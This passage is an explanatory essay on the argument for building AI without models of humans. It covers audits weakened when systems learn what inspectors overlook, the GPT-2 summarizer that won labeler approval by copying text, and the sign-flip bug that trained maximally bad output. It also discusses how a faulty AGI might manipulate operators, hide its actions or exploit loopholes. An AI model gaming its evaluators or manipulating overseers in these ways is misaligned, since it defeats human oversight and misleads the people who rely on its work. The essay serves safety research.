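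They called this a case of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. If a railway pays its managers for every train that reaches the end of the line on time, some trains will start skipping stations, and punctuality will no longer be a fair guide to the quality of the service.

Kumar and Garrabrant compared human modeling to preparing for an exam by studying past papers. If a student studies the subject, her score is a fairly good guide to what she knows. If she studies past papers, her score mostly measures how good she is at exams, and a very high score is even weaker evidence that she knows the subject. Shah, summarizing the essay in the Alignment Newsletter in April 2019, compared human approval to a *test set*, the data that engineers keep out of a system's training so they can check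 it fairly afterward. Under this comparison, a system that has learned to predict approval has already seen the test, so approval is no longer a fair check.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 10 percent of a machine's designs are good, and inspectors pass 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, they pass 90 good ones and 90 bad ones, so half of the designs that pass are good. Now suppose the share of good designs is the same and the inspectors are just as careful, but the machine has learned what they overlook. They might then pass 60 percent of the bad designs. That would be 540 bad designs alongside the 90 good ones, so only about 14 percent of the designs that pass would be good.

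In general, if *g* is the share of designs that are good, *a* is the share of good designs that pass and *b* is the share of bad designs that pass, then

P(good, given a pass) = *ga* / [*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*]

Kumar and Garrabrant's claim is that human modeling raises *b*.

They put this in terms of *mutual information*, which is the amount, usually measured in bits, by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, learning the inspectors' verdict gives about 0.21 bits of information about whether a design is good when they pass 10 percent of bad designs, and about 0.03 bits when they pass 60 percent. Kumar and Garrabrant argued that human modeling increases the mutual information between the machine's output and the inspectors' judgment, and so makes the audit less independent.

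This is a slightly awkward way to define independence. A good engineer and a good inspector agree about many things because both know that tunnels flood, and that doesn't make the inspection worthless. The audit is less useful when the machine has information about the inspectors' mistakes. Shah similarly objected that a machine whose designs people approve of must already have some information about what people prefer, so its makers can't both pass the audit and keep the machine free of human models.

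A machine could learn that passengers hate changing trains without learning that inspectors rarely read the appendix. The first fact improves its designs, while the second only makes them more likely to pass inspection. But Kumar and Garrabrant's definition of a human model covers both, and a machine that learns from people's approval will tend to learn both together.

The argument also assumes that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one. This is plausible for a transit system, since a convincing passenger forecast takes far less work than a railway that people will use, and nobody can check the forecast against actual use until years after construction. It is false for a mathematical proof that a simple program can check line by line, because an invalid proof that passes, if one exists at all, is harder to find than a valid one. The audit argument therefore applies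 best to work that people judge by general impression.

### Pressure from training and from debugging

Leaving out human models does not make an audit fully independent. When engineers see a strange or flawed design, they reject it, change the system and try again. They keep the versions that pass, and some of these pass only because inspectors miss their flaws. Kumar and Garrabrant called this *outer-loop optimization*, because the selection happens outside the system, through repeated rounds of auditing and debugging.

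The effect can be strong. Suppose half of the engineers' versions are "plain" and half are "flattering." Both kinds produce good designs 10 percent of the time, and inspectors pass 90 percent of those. Inspectors also pass 10 percent of the bad designs from plain versions and 60 percent of the bad designs from flattering ones. In total, they pass 18 percent of designs from plain versions and 63 percent from flattering ones. If the engineers keep a version because its design passed, there is a 78 percent chance that it is flattering, even though nobody tried to deceive anyone.

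A system with a model of approval can do this sort of selection by itself whenever it compares two designs during training or planning. Kumar and Garrabrant thought this *in-loop* pressure was much worse because it happens far more often. The system can query its model millions of times, while a team of engineers might hold fifty audits.

This spoils the audit only if the predictor is good. A crude one will give high scores to designs that inspectors would find absurd and reject. Kumar and Garrabrant concluded that developers should model humans very well or not at all, and should decide which early on. But the better the model of human approval, the less developers can learn by asking people whether they approve.

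### Judges who liked copying

A real experiment from the same year shows in-loop pressure. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes how researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write summaries that people would like. Paid labelers picked the best of four summaries at a time, and GPT-2 learned to write summaries that scored highly with a *reward model*, a network that predicts the labelers' choices. The accompanying paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), reports that the reward model learned from at most 60,000 human comparisons and scored about two million pieces of text from GPT-2.

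The labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 84 percent of the time for news articles and 96 percent of the time for Reddit posts. But the model was mostly copying. 98 percent of the sentences in its news summaries and 71 percent of those in its Reddit summaries came straight from the original text.

The researchers disagreed with the labelers and thought the human-written summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. They had told the labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, and a labeler in a hurry can check a copied sentence quickly. OpenAI suspected that many labelers were following a simple rule of selecting summaries that copied.

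An audit by the same labelers under the same instructions would have led the researchers to conclude that their model wrote better summaries than people do. They found otherwise by reading the summaries themselves, and the reward model had not learned to predict what they would think. This is very close to what Kumar and Garrabrant meant by an independent audit.

The same experiment also contains evidence against them. The researchers tested a trivial program that copied the first three sentences of its input. It had no model of anybody, yet the labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 97 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 89 percent for news. They also preferred its summaries to the trained model's, by 55 percent to 45 for Reddit posts and 60 to 40 for news.

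Ignorance of the judges therefore lowers the share of a machine's faults that they can't see, but it doesn't make any particular fault easier to catch. If judges can't see a fault, they will miss it whether the machine put it there by design or by accident. A transit planner that knows nothing about its inspectors might produce a hundred different flaws, of which they would catch ninety. One that has studied them would tend to produce the ten they would miss. The benefit disappears if, as with the copied summaries, the easiest way to do the job happens to be one that the judges overrate.

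Shah agreed that fewer independent audits would raise the risk, other things being equal, but thought this mattered far less than getting the AI's design right to begin with. The formula supports his view if human models help a lot with design. If learning from people raised the share of good designs to 90 percent, a design that passed would be good 93 percent of the time, even with inspectors who passed 60 percent of the bad ones. If doing without human models reduced the share of good designs from 10 percent to 2, a design that passed would be good only about 16 percent of the time, even with the more reliable audit.

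But the group in Kumar and Garrabrant's example holds an audit because it doesn't know what share of the designs is good. If it wrongly believes the share is 90 percent, it needs the audit to discover the mistake, and inspectors who pass most bad designs are unlikely to reveal it.

### Mistakes in building the machine

The other main argument is that researchers who know in theory how to build a safe AGI could still make an ordinary programming error. Kumar and Garrabrant asked readers to picture all the systems that might be built, arranged by how closely they resemble the intended design. Because an error may leave the builders with a system close to the one they wanted, all the nearby systems should be safe too.

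A bug changes how a system's behavior depends on what it knows. If the system knows a lot about human preferences, its faulty behavior may depend on those preferences. Kumar and Garrabrant thought this was more dangerous than faulty behavior unrelated to human preferences. They described three ways such behavior could arise: the system could have the wrong values, it could manipulate people, or somebody could threaten it.

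To illustrate the risk of wrong values, they imagined builders who intend an AGI to do one limited task but implement it so badly that it pursues some goal without limit. They would rather this goal be something abstract, such as solving puzzles, than something close to human preferences. Their toy example is a plus sign that should have been a minus. That mistake would have made AlphaGo Zero learn to lose at Go, but it would make a machine meant to satisfy human preferences try to frustrate them as thoroughly as it could.

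The Alignment Newsletter compared the worst outcomes of AI with and without human models. An AI without human models might fill the world with paperclips and cause human extinction because people were in its way. An AI with human models might instead maximize human suffering, or keep people alive to answer email all day.

### The flipped sign at OpenAI

Seven months after the essay appeared, OpenAI reported a real bug of this kind, and a reader suggested adding it to the essay. The bug occurred in the same work on GPT-2, in a task where the model had to continue a book passage in a positive and happy way. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reprints the labelers' instructions, which were to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never choose it, even if its attitude was positive.

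The training balanced two aims. It rewarded text that the reward model scored highly, and it penalized the model for drifting too far from the language it had written before. Without that penalty, GPT-2 produced strings of repeated words that scored well but meant nothing. If *ρ*(*y*) is the probability that the original GPT-2 writes a continuation *y*, and *r*(*y*) is the reward for it, a perfectly trained model would write *y* with a probability proportional to

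*ρ*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / *β*)

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Take three continuations that the original model would write equally often, with rewards of +2, 0 and −2, and let *β* be 1. The trained model would choose them about 87, 12 and 2 percent of the time. It would still hardly ever write gibberish, because *ρ* is tiny for gibberish.

While reorganizing the code, somebody accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. OpenAI says this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while optimizing for the most negative reaction. It behaved roughly as if the formula had a minus sign in front of *r* and was otherwise unchanged. In the example with three continuations, it would have chosen the worst one 87 percent of the time.

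The model quickly learned to write nothing but sexually explicit text, even when it started from an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice until training had finished. They later wrote that the bug was remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output." They suggested giving labelers something like the cord that Toyota factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

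The episode fits Kumar and Garrabrant's argument well. The reward model had learned what people most wanted to avoid so that GPT-2 could avoid it, and a small error trained GPT-2 to produce it instead. An error in a system without this information could not have had the same effect.

Even so, a flipped sign leads to the worst outcomes only if almost everything else works. A participant in the forum discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* (a hyperexistential catastrophe is one worse than extinction) pointed out that the AI would need a correct description of what people want, or it would use them as fuel or building material. The rest of the AGI would also have to be nearly perfect, which suggested to him that the probability was near zero. Another participant asked in reply whether this wasn't exactly what had happened to GPT-2.

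That reply is better than it may look. Programmers usually change systems that already work, so a working system with one wrong sign isn't such a strange coincidence. Testing before release would probably reveal the problem, but a later update could reintroduce it. OpenAI's bug, though, was harmless and obvious to anyone who read a page of the output. A capable AGI with a flipped sign might do a lot of damage before anyone noticed, or it might behave so bizarrely in its first hour of training that its builders switched it off.

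Shah rejected the argument's picture of AI. He found it implausible that developers would build a general-purpose optimizer, insert a mathematical description of what people value and then be unable to correct it, and he thought no one had offered another picture in which such a mistake would be very bad. Today's language models don't contain a line of code that specifies their values, so a finished model has no single sign to flip, but developers still commonly train them with reward models.

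*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes how a reward model can go badly wrong without a sign error. The researchers further trained existing reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as better. The reward models then preferred harmful answers even when the questions were general. This didn't happen in a comparison group trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as better. Language models trained on the same harmful pairs showed a much weaker preference for harmful answers than the reward models did.

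The researchers chose harmful labels on purpose, but swapping two columns in a data file could produce the same labels by accident. Their result suggests that mistakes can have especially large effects in a network built to predict what people prefer. It does not show how an AI trained with such a reward model would behave, and the AI's developers would have a chance to notice the problem first.

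How much this matters depends on how someone compares terrible outcomes. An AGI that pursued puzzles without limit could still kill everyone to get more computers. Kumar and Garrabrant claimed only that human models make the very worst outcomes more likely. Avoiding human models doesn't gain much here for someone who thinks extinction is about as bad as anything could be. But if someone thinks a world full of deliberate suffering would be many times worse, even a small reduction in its probability could be worth a lot.

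### Manipulation and threats

The argument about audits also applies to behaviour that nobody plans to audit. A faulty AGI might break into secure computers, hide what it was doing or manipulate its operators. Kumar and Garrabrant thought a good psychological model of people would make all of this much easier, because the AGI could use it to predict which mistakes people would make, which loopholes they would overlook and how they would react to its actions.

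They added that human modeling is "very close to human manipulation in design space," meaning that a small change could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them. For example, an assistant might be designed to draft a hundred versions of a memo, predict how the mayor will respond to each, and choose the one she is least likely to misunderstand. A programmer could change one line of code so that it chooses the version she is most likely to approve, which would make it a tool for manipulating her.

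A system without the predictor would need much more than a one-line change. Shah fully accepted this point, though he disputed nearly all the others. The point is probably weakest for breaking into computers, where knowing software matters more than knowing people, but many break-ins begin with an employee who trusts a fraudulent email.

Kumar and Garrabrant also argued that if an AGI cares about what people value, someone can coerce it by threatening to destroy those things. A hostile government or another AI might threaten to torture prisoners unless the AGI handed over its weapons designs. The same threat would have no effect on an AGI that cared only about puzzles, so an attacker would have no reason to make it.

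Shah replied that this argument conflicts with the aim of building an AI that shares human values. He saw a choice between an AI that shares those values, which others can threaten, and one that doesn't, so that threats against it won't hurt people. He preferred the first. Another commenter answered that an AI that shares human values might still handle threats badly, and that a good design would stop one failure from leading to a worse one. Shah thought an AI that gave in to an enormous demand without consulting anyone would already be failing to do what people wanted.

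The threat argument applies to an AI that cares about human values, and an AI can know about those values without caring about them. For example, a machine could predict people's preferences very accurately while following only its operators' orders. Keeping values out of the machine also doesn't remove the danger, because the operators still have values and somebody could threaten them instead. Leaving values out helps only if the machine would have given in to threats that its operators would have resisted.

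### What might exist inside the machine

The two smaller benefits depend on whether modeling human preferences makes a machine more likely to simulate something humanlike. One is a lower risk of mind crime, which is harm that a machine might do to conscious beings inside its own computations.

Shah thought mind crime was worth worrying about mainly if one expects AI to turn out badly. If it turns out well, he argued, people would presumably stop mind crime fairly quickly. He said he was relying on a view that adds up all the good and bad in the long-term future, which makes a short period of harm count for little. Someone who gives more weight to the victims in that period will be less reassured.

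The other benefit is a lower risk of *unexpected agents*, which are parts of a system that pursue goals of their own. People pursue goals, so a machine that searches for a program to predict them may find one that also pursues goals. To predict a chess master's next move, for instance, a machine might use a program that looks for winning moves. If that program influenced more than the prediction, it might pursue something the designers never wanted.

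Kumar and Garrabrant thought that human modeling increases this risk only slightly. Shah agreed that any increase was small, and he wasn't convinced that there was one. A machine can seek goals without modeling humans. AlphaGo Zero, for example, looks for winning moves even though it didn't learn from any human games.

### The claim that researchers had neglected the subject

Kumar and Garrabrant asked the field to put more effort into AI without human models while continuing the usual approaches. As evidence that researchers had neglected the subject, they listed five prominent research programs, all of which included human modeling in their usual form.

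| Research program | Method | Human model |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated distillation and amplification | A person answers hard questions with help from copies of an AI, a new AI learns to imitate the combination, and the process repeats | The AI imitates human reasoning |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner | The systems learn what convinces the judge |
| Recursive reward modeling | People evaluate an AI's work with help from other AIs they have trained | A network predicts people's evaluations |
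| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | A person and a machine work toward a goal that only the person knows | The machine infers the goal from the person's behavior |
| Value learning | A machine estimates what people value from evidence about them | The estimate itself |

They acknowledged that some technical results from these programs might still be useful if an algorithm replaced the person giving feedback. Early experiments on amplification had used an algorithm in that role. An AI trained this way could learn to solve problems in small steps without learning anything about how people solve them.

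Kumar and Garrabrant also mentioned existing research that didn't rely on human models. It included work on confinement, oracles and tools, as well as on *safely interruptible agents*, which don't learn to stop people from interrupting them, and *impact measures*, which penalize a machine for its side effects. But they noted that impact measures make most sense for a machine that acts in the real world, and that such a machine probably has to model people anyway.

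Most of the remaining work was theoretical, such as MIRI's research on the foundations of agency. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted what they called engineering-focused research, in which somebody proposes an approach and sets out the next steps for trying it. They thought almost all such research assumed the use of human models. Their suggestions included ways to measure side effects without reference to people, ways to stop a machine from exploiting loopholes in its instructions, better confinement, and more uses for machines that do only limited tasks. They also suggested promoting lines of AI research that were less likely to produce human models by default.

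Their preference for engineering makes sense given the rest of their argument. An audit is useful only when there is a machine to audit, and a general theory of agency would not tell anyone how to get a transit design from a machine that has no model of passengers. However, the essay calls for engineering research without including a design for such a machine or an experiment to start with.

### How people received the essay

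Shah put the essay among the highlights of the Alignment Newsletter. He didn't disagree with its reasoning, but he did disagree with its main thrust. He thought that an AI without human models would not be useful enough for people to choose it. He accepted that researchers had neglected the subject.

By May 2024, more than forty later posts and comments had linked to *Thoughts on Human Models*, including Hubinger's overview of proposals for safe AI and several on neuroscience, interpretability and debate. People who work on AI safety therefore continued to cite it, though they did not necessarily agree with it. One reader called it "not flashy or mind-blowing" but "solid," and another wrote that it had drawn attention to an underappreciated strategy.

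Members of LessWrong, one of the online forums where the essay appeared, were less enthusiastic. When they voted on the best posts of 2019, it tied for 76th place in the results, published in February 2021. A colleague of Garrabrant's was sad and surprised, because he considered it one of the five or so most important posts for AI safety on the site in five years.

Some members said they avoided voting on technical posts about AI because they didn't feel able to judge them. That probably doesn't explain the essay's low rank, since posts about AI received about as many votes as other posts, and ranking all posts by average instead of total vote gave nearly the same order.

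Garrabrant was not surprised. He had been promoting the idea for a few years, including at conferences, and he thought the main problem was that neither he nor the essay offered a workable alternative to using human models. He wondered whether it would help to give people a concrete plan, even an unrealistic one. Researchers could work out what they would do with unlimited computing power, and meanwhile build an AI that knew enough science and engineering, but nothing about people, to plan how to turn Jupiter into a computer. They could then build the computer and use it. He worried that the Jupiter example would distract people from the question.

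Shah said he would be more excited if there were an alternative, but he doubted anyone could find one. He also wanted essays of this kind to estimate how much difference their proposals would make, rather than point to several ways things could go badly. That criticism is fair, because Kumar and Garrabrant gave no probabilities for the dangers they described and commented on the size of only one, unexpected agents.

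In the same exchange, Garrabrant said the essay had probably failed to convey his real reason for wanting to avoid human models, which had more to do with watching what a machine thinks about than with auditing what it produces. Shah offered to discuss it further, and Bensinger published their conversation that August.

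## What would leaving humans out cost?

Vinge gave the earliest answer, in 1993. He expected safety rules to make a machine less capable, so he thought competition between people would favor the more dangerous versions. He argued that laws wouldn't help, because every advance in automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding it only means "someone else will get them first." The ban he had in mind came from fiction and applied to "a machine in the form of the mind of man," wording very close to the commandment in *Dune* that gave the behaviorist genie its first name.

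His argument applies to AI without human models only to the extent that knowing about people makes a machine better at its job. AlphaFold beat its rivals at predicting protein structures without modeling people, but a machine that sold insurance would do very badly without some idea of what worries its customers. Kumar and Garrabrant's transit planner is somewhere in between, as is much of the work people would want an AGI to do.

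### From agency to knowledge

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern explained in more detail how a safety restriction can make an AI uncompetitive. The essay discussed Karnofsky's restriction, which makes the AI a tool and leaves every action to a person.

If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time each decision takes, improving the machine can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. In Gwern's example, a person causes half the delay in a high-speed trading system, so better software can at most double its speed.

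The person may also make the results worse. In *advanced chess*, a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. Gwern writes that from around 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick.

Agents can also learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the smallest effective dose of a drug among 1,024 candidates. A system that must choose all its tests in advance needs about a thousand to be sure of the answer. One that sees each result before choosing the next test needs only ten, because each test rules out half the remaining doses. The gains in real experiments are usually smaller, but Gwern cites designs that improve on a simple even split of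 the tests by 50 percent or more.

Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents, but argues that the pressure to adopt them would always be there.

Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to report, so with enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, it should never do worse than a tool. The same proof seems to work for knowledge, since a machine that understands people can ignore that understanding, but a machine that learns may not learn what to ignore. AlphaGo Zero beat the original AlphaGo without learning from human moves. It had other advantages, but its victory showed that human moves were not essential.

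Most of the gains from agency don't require knowledge of people. A system that looks for the right dose, for example, needs only the test results. Designers could therefore build an agent that chooses its own experiments without giving it models of humans.

Leaving humans out is difficult because agents tend to end up working among people. Gwern argues that customers want results more than advice, and someone who asks for directions would rather just arrive. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, similarly explains that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. A route planner can work with a map and traffic data, but a self-driving car has to predict whether a child at the curb is about to run into the road.

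YouTube's recommendations show both pressures. Gwern mentions that YouTube switched from a system that predicted the next video to one that used reinforcement learning, which means learning from the consequences of its own choices. This kind of recommender is an agent that learns about people.

### The difficulties that the proponents conceded

*Thoughts on Human Models* acknowledges four difficulties in doing without human models, one of which is finding a use for the resulting machine. Suppose researchers have a machine that contains no models of humans but can prove any provable theorem or build any object atom by atom. It could make a nerve gas as easily as a medicine, and Kumar and Garrabrant doubted that giving such a machine to everyone, or to a few people, would by itself lead to a future that reflected human values.

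Somebody would also have to restate each useful job, by hand or with the help of other systems that don't model humans, so that it made no reference to people. A hospital could probably restate the problem of long waits in terms of rooms, equipment and the length of each procedure, but it's hard to see how it could do the same for the problem of frightening wards.

Restating a job may not remove all traces of people, so the machine may still form an implicit human model. Kumar and Garrabrant warned that puzzles are especially revealing when someone designed them to encode a human problem. Suppose a company disguises its staff schedule as a puzzle about fitting tiles onto a grid. No tile is longer than eight squares, most have a gap near the middle, and only a few may cover the last two of every seven columns. A machine that solved many such puzzles could learn a fair amount about working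 hours, lunch and weekends. The company could hide these patterns by dropping some of the constraints, but it would get a worse schedule.

Shah and several colleagues had studied how a machine could deliberately use such traces. For example, an untrampled flower bed beside a busy path is evidence that people have taken care to walk around it.

Explicit instructions also tend to leave out things that people care about. Suppose the transit planner's only goal is to reduce the average journey time on a line with 10,000 daily passengers. Closing one station would shorten the journey by 2 minutes for 9,800 of them and lengthen it by 25 minutes for the other 200. The average falls by about a minute and a half, so the planner closes the station, which serves a hospital. The designers can add a rule about hospitals, but the planner may then close a station beside a school for blind children.

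Designers who allow human models can have the machine work out what people meant, an approach known as "do what I mean." Kumar and Garrabrant found it hard to see how to automate turning a vague request into a correct specification without modeling humans. In the conversation Bensinger published in 2021, Shah argued that developers would have turned to human feedback even without safety concerns, because it is much easier than writing down the goal, and Garrabrant agreed.

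Even with perfect specifications, a machine that models people might perform better. A research chemist can often tell which of a hundred odd results is worth following up, though she may not be able to explain how. An AI that learned to copy her choices could acquire the skill without anyone having to understand it. It would probably also learn what she finds boring and what she thinks her colleagues will accept, because these influence the same choices. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that information about preferences might be hard to separate from such abilities.

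### Twenty bits, or three

Shah thought the main problem with the idea was the loss of usefulness. A machine could behave in a vast number of ways, and people would be happy with very few of them. To get one of those few, somebody has to supply information about what people want, and a machine with less of it will be less useful.

Suppose a machine has 2²⁰ possible behaviors, or about a million, and people want only one of them. Identifying that one takes 20 bits of information. If the designers are wary of human models and give the machine a simple rule that supplies only 3 bits, the rule eliminates seven-eighths of the behaviors and leaves 131,072. A machine that chose among these at random would almost never do what people wanted.

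People are usually less particular than this. If 1,024 of the million behaviors would be good enough, and the rule excludes none of them, the machine has a 1 in 128 chance of choosing a good one. In general, if there are 2ⁿ possible behaviors and 2ᵍ good ones, and the instructions supply *k* bits, the chance is

2^(*g* + *k* − *n*)

until it reaches 1. Each further bit doubles the chance of getting something useful. But Shah's point is that each one is also information about human preferences, which Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out of the machine. On this account, designers can't reduce the danger without reducing the usefulness as well.

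The arithmetic is right, but not all the missing information has to be about people. Go has vastly more than a million possible strategies, yet AlphaGo Zero found an excellent one by computation, from rules that fit on a page and define what counts as winning. Similarly, a request for a molecule that binds to a certain protein takes only a few words, and physics determines which molecules qualify. Information about people becomes necessary when a request has many unstated conditions, such as that the molecule must not destroy the patient's sense of taste.

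People can also supply missing bits during the work. Seventeen well-chosen yes-or-no questions would recover the 17 bits the simple rule left out, and at one answer a minute, a user could answer them in about a quarter of an hour. But at that rate, a job with 10,000 bits of unstated conditions would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of working days. A rival machine that could predict most of the answers would finish much sooner.

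The machine would learn something from every answer, but seventeen facts about what passengers need from a railway would help it manipulate its inspectors much less than a general model of how those inspectors think. Shah's argument is about how much the machine knows about human preferences, but the danger depends a good deal on which facts it knows.

### Who could afford it

Shah concluded that developers could accept losing this much usefulness in only two situations. In the first, the world coordinates so well that nobody builds the more useful and more dangerous machine. In the second, one project is so far ahead that it can perform a pivotal act, one that ends the danger from its rivals, before any of them catches up. Christiano had said much the same about the behaviorist genie.

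A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on coordination. Suppose five developers each have a 10 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, independently of one another, and leaving out human models would cut a developer's chance to 2 percent. If none of them leaves out human models, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 41 percent. If one does, the chance falls only to 36 percent, and the drop may be smaller if customers move to the other four and help them grow. If all five do, the chance is just under 10 percent.

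A project with a long lead wouldn't have to worry about losing customers, but its machine would still have to be able to carry out the pivotal act. The more its designers left out, the less likely the machine would be to have that ability.

Kumar and Garrabrant had asked for a smaller sacrifice than Shah's argument suggests. They wanted research into safety methods that work without human models, partly so that the methods would be ready if somebody built a highly capable AGI that happened not to use such models. For instance, an AI trained entirely in physics simulations might prove far more capable than anyone expected. Its developers would then need a way to make it safe without first teaching it about people, and they wouldn't have given up any usefulness to avoid human models. Shah's objection has little force in that case, though the case may be unlikely.

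### Can a machine limit its impact without knowing what matters?

Kumar and Garrabrant also hoped for a way to measure side effects without reference to people. Leaving out human models would then be much less of a drawback, because a machine that changed little outside its task would need fewer instructions about what to avoid. Stuart Armstrong, who helped design the counterfactual oracle, doubted that anyone could find such a measure. After many failed attempts of his own, he thought a machine needed at least *partial preferences*, meaning a rough indication of which things matter to people and how much those things can acceptably change.

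Armstrong imagined an AI that can turn on a yellow light or start a nuclear war. Any sane person would call the light the low-impact choice. But somebody could write a scoring rule that gives 100 points if no yellow light comes on in the room during the next hour and subtracts an unimaginably large number if one does. By that rule, starting the war has less impact than turning on the light. Armstrong himself calls the rule very stupid, but it means that no machine can have a low impact by every possible rule. Designers have to decide which rules count, and they need to know something about human values to do that.

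Physics doesn't make the decision for them. Every action changes the world irreversibly, if only by stirring the air. A designer might write a simple measure of impact as

impact = *w*₁|Δ*x*₁| + *w*₂|Δ*x*₂| + …

where each Δ*x* is a change in some feature of the world and each weight *w* sets how much that change matters. Instruments can measure the changes. But a robot that protects the vases in a room and ignores the air currents has a large weight for vases and a weight of zero for air currents, and those weights come from people. Armstrong thought that oracles, tools and corrigible machines had the same problem, because their designers also have to draw a line between safe behavior and dangerous behavior.

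One reader answered that people often solve problems for which no method works in every conceivable case. The reader argued that a machine with sensible concepts would probably never consider a scoring rule about yellow lights. Designers could therefore reason informally and still be justifiably confident of a good result, though not to one part in a billion. Armstrong agreed that the rule was unreasonable but said this was his point, since somebody has to define what a reasonable rule is.

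Another reader thought the measure should be based on what can still be achieved after an action. By this measure, a nuclear war has a huge impact because it would wreck a machine's ability to pursue almost any goal, while switching on a light leaves that ability nearly unchanged. Designers would need to know very little about people to use this measure. But it could miss harms that don't affect the machine. If a drug destroyed patients' sense of taste, the machine that designed it would be as capable as before.

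If Armstrong is right, AI without human models can't be completely free of human preferences, but the drawback may be modest. He considered partial preferences strictly easier to define than a full account of human values, because people who disagree deeply about morality still agree that a cautious robot shouldn't smash vases. Designers could therefore write down many of the weights themselves. A dangerous machine could learn from the list what its owners would hate to lose, which would help it threaten them, but it would learn little about how to deceive them.

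### What happened in mathematics

By 2026 there was some evidence of how specialized systems compare with general ones. AlphaFold had shown that a specialized system could excel in a science without learning from human prose. But in mathematics, some of the most striking recent results had come from general models that learned from human writing, even though the subject ought to suit specialized systems even better. A theorem is true or false whatever people think of it, and a program can check a formal proof.

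Tier 4 is the hardest group of problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organization Epoch AI. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) corrected many errors and has 43 problems. But corrections are unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

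Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI also offers to ChatGPT subscribers, can read a problem in the words a mathematician would use. A specialist model trained only on formal proofs would need someone to translate the problem into formal language first.

The scores don't measure how much Astra's knowledge of people helped. A model that learns from human writing learns centuries of mathematics along with everything else. Perhaps only the mathematics matters, or perhaps Astra has also learned from people how to recognize a promising approach, the sort of skill that Kumar and Garrabrant feared would be hard to separate from human preferences. To find out, somebody would have to spend as much as Astra cost on a system that learned from formal mathematics alone. Few companies have a commercial reason to do that, because they can also sell a general model for customer support, programming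 and legal work.

OpenAI (October 2026) went further in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which released 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not made public. They include a claimed proof, for one special class of objects, of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. The Next Web (October 2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, reported OpenAI's warning that results without such formal proofs could contain errors, so it's too early to treat the whole collection as established mathematics.

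The Lean proofs also weaken the case for leaving models of humans out of AI used for mathematics. A mathematician who referees an ordinary manuscript may be swayed by a confident style and familiar phrasing, and a model trained on published papers can produce both. A formal proof passes or fails regardless of how well its author understands the reader. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians were asking, but that is much less work than checking the proof. A developer could therefore keep a general model and use Lean for the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted. However, this would not prevent the model from manipulating people outside its proofs, and few other fields have anything like Lean.

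### Would developers agree to pay?

The coordination that Shah thought necessary had prominent supporters by the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators, as ANI (September 2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*.

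Companies had also begun to accept some losses for the sake of safety. The Associated Press (September 2026) described one such decision in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*. Reuters reported another later that month in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

This willingness had limits. Six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, but the agreement was voluntary, according to NDTV Profit (September 2026) in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...*, and no court can enforce it. Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor (February 2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer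 pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to Shah's reasoning about when a developer can accept a sacrifice.

Coordination on the pace of AI development is probably more plausible than it was in 2019, but an agreement to leave out human models would require much more. If every company pauses for three months, none falls behind and all can sell the same products afterward, but they would have to give up most of those products if they stopped training on human text. This would have been a far smaller loss in 2019, when GPT-2 was learning to copy sentences into summaries. None of Amodei's three proposals limits what an AI may know about people.

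His evaluators could make such an agreement easier to enforce, since they would work inside the company and could inspect its training data. They would find it much harder to tell what a finished network had inferred about people from the data that remained.

A single project with a commanding lead is also hard to find. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as tied for first place in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 took the lead before the end of the month. Some companies have stronger unreleased models, but their rivals may too. A company that used a short lead to build a less capable machine would have to know exactly what it wanted the machine to do.

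## Is a system that never thinks about people easier to oversee?

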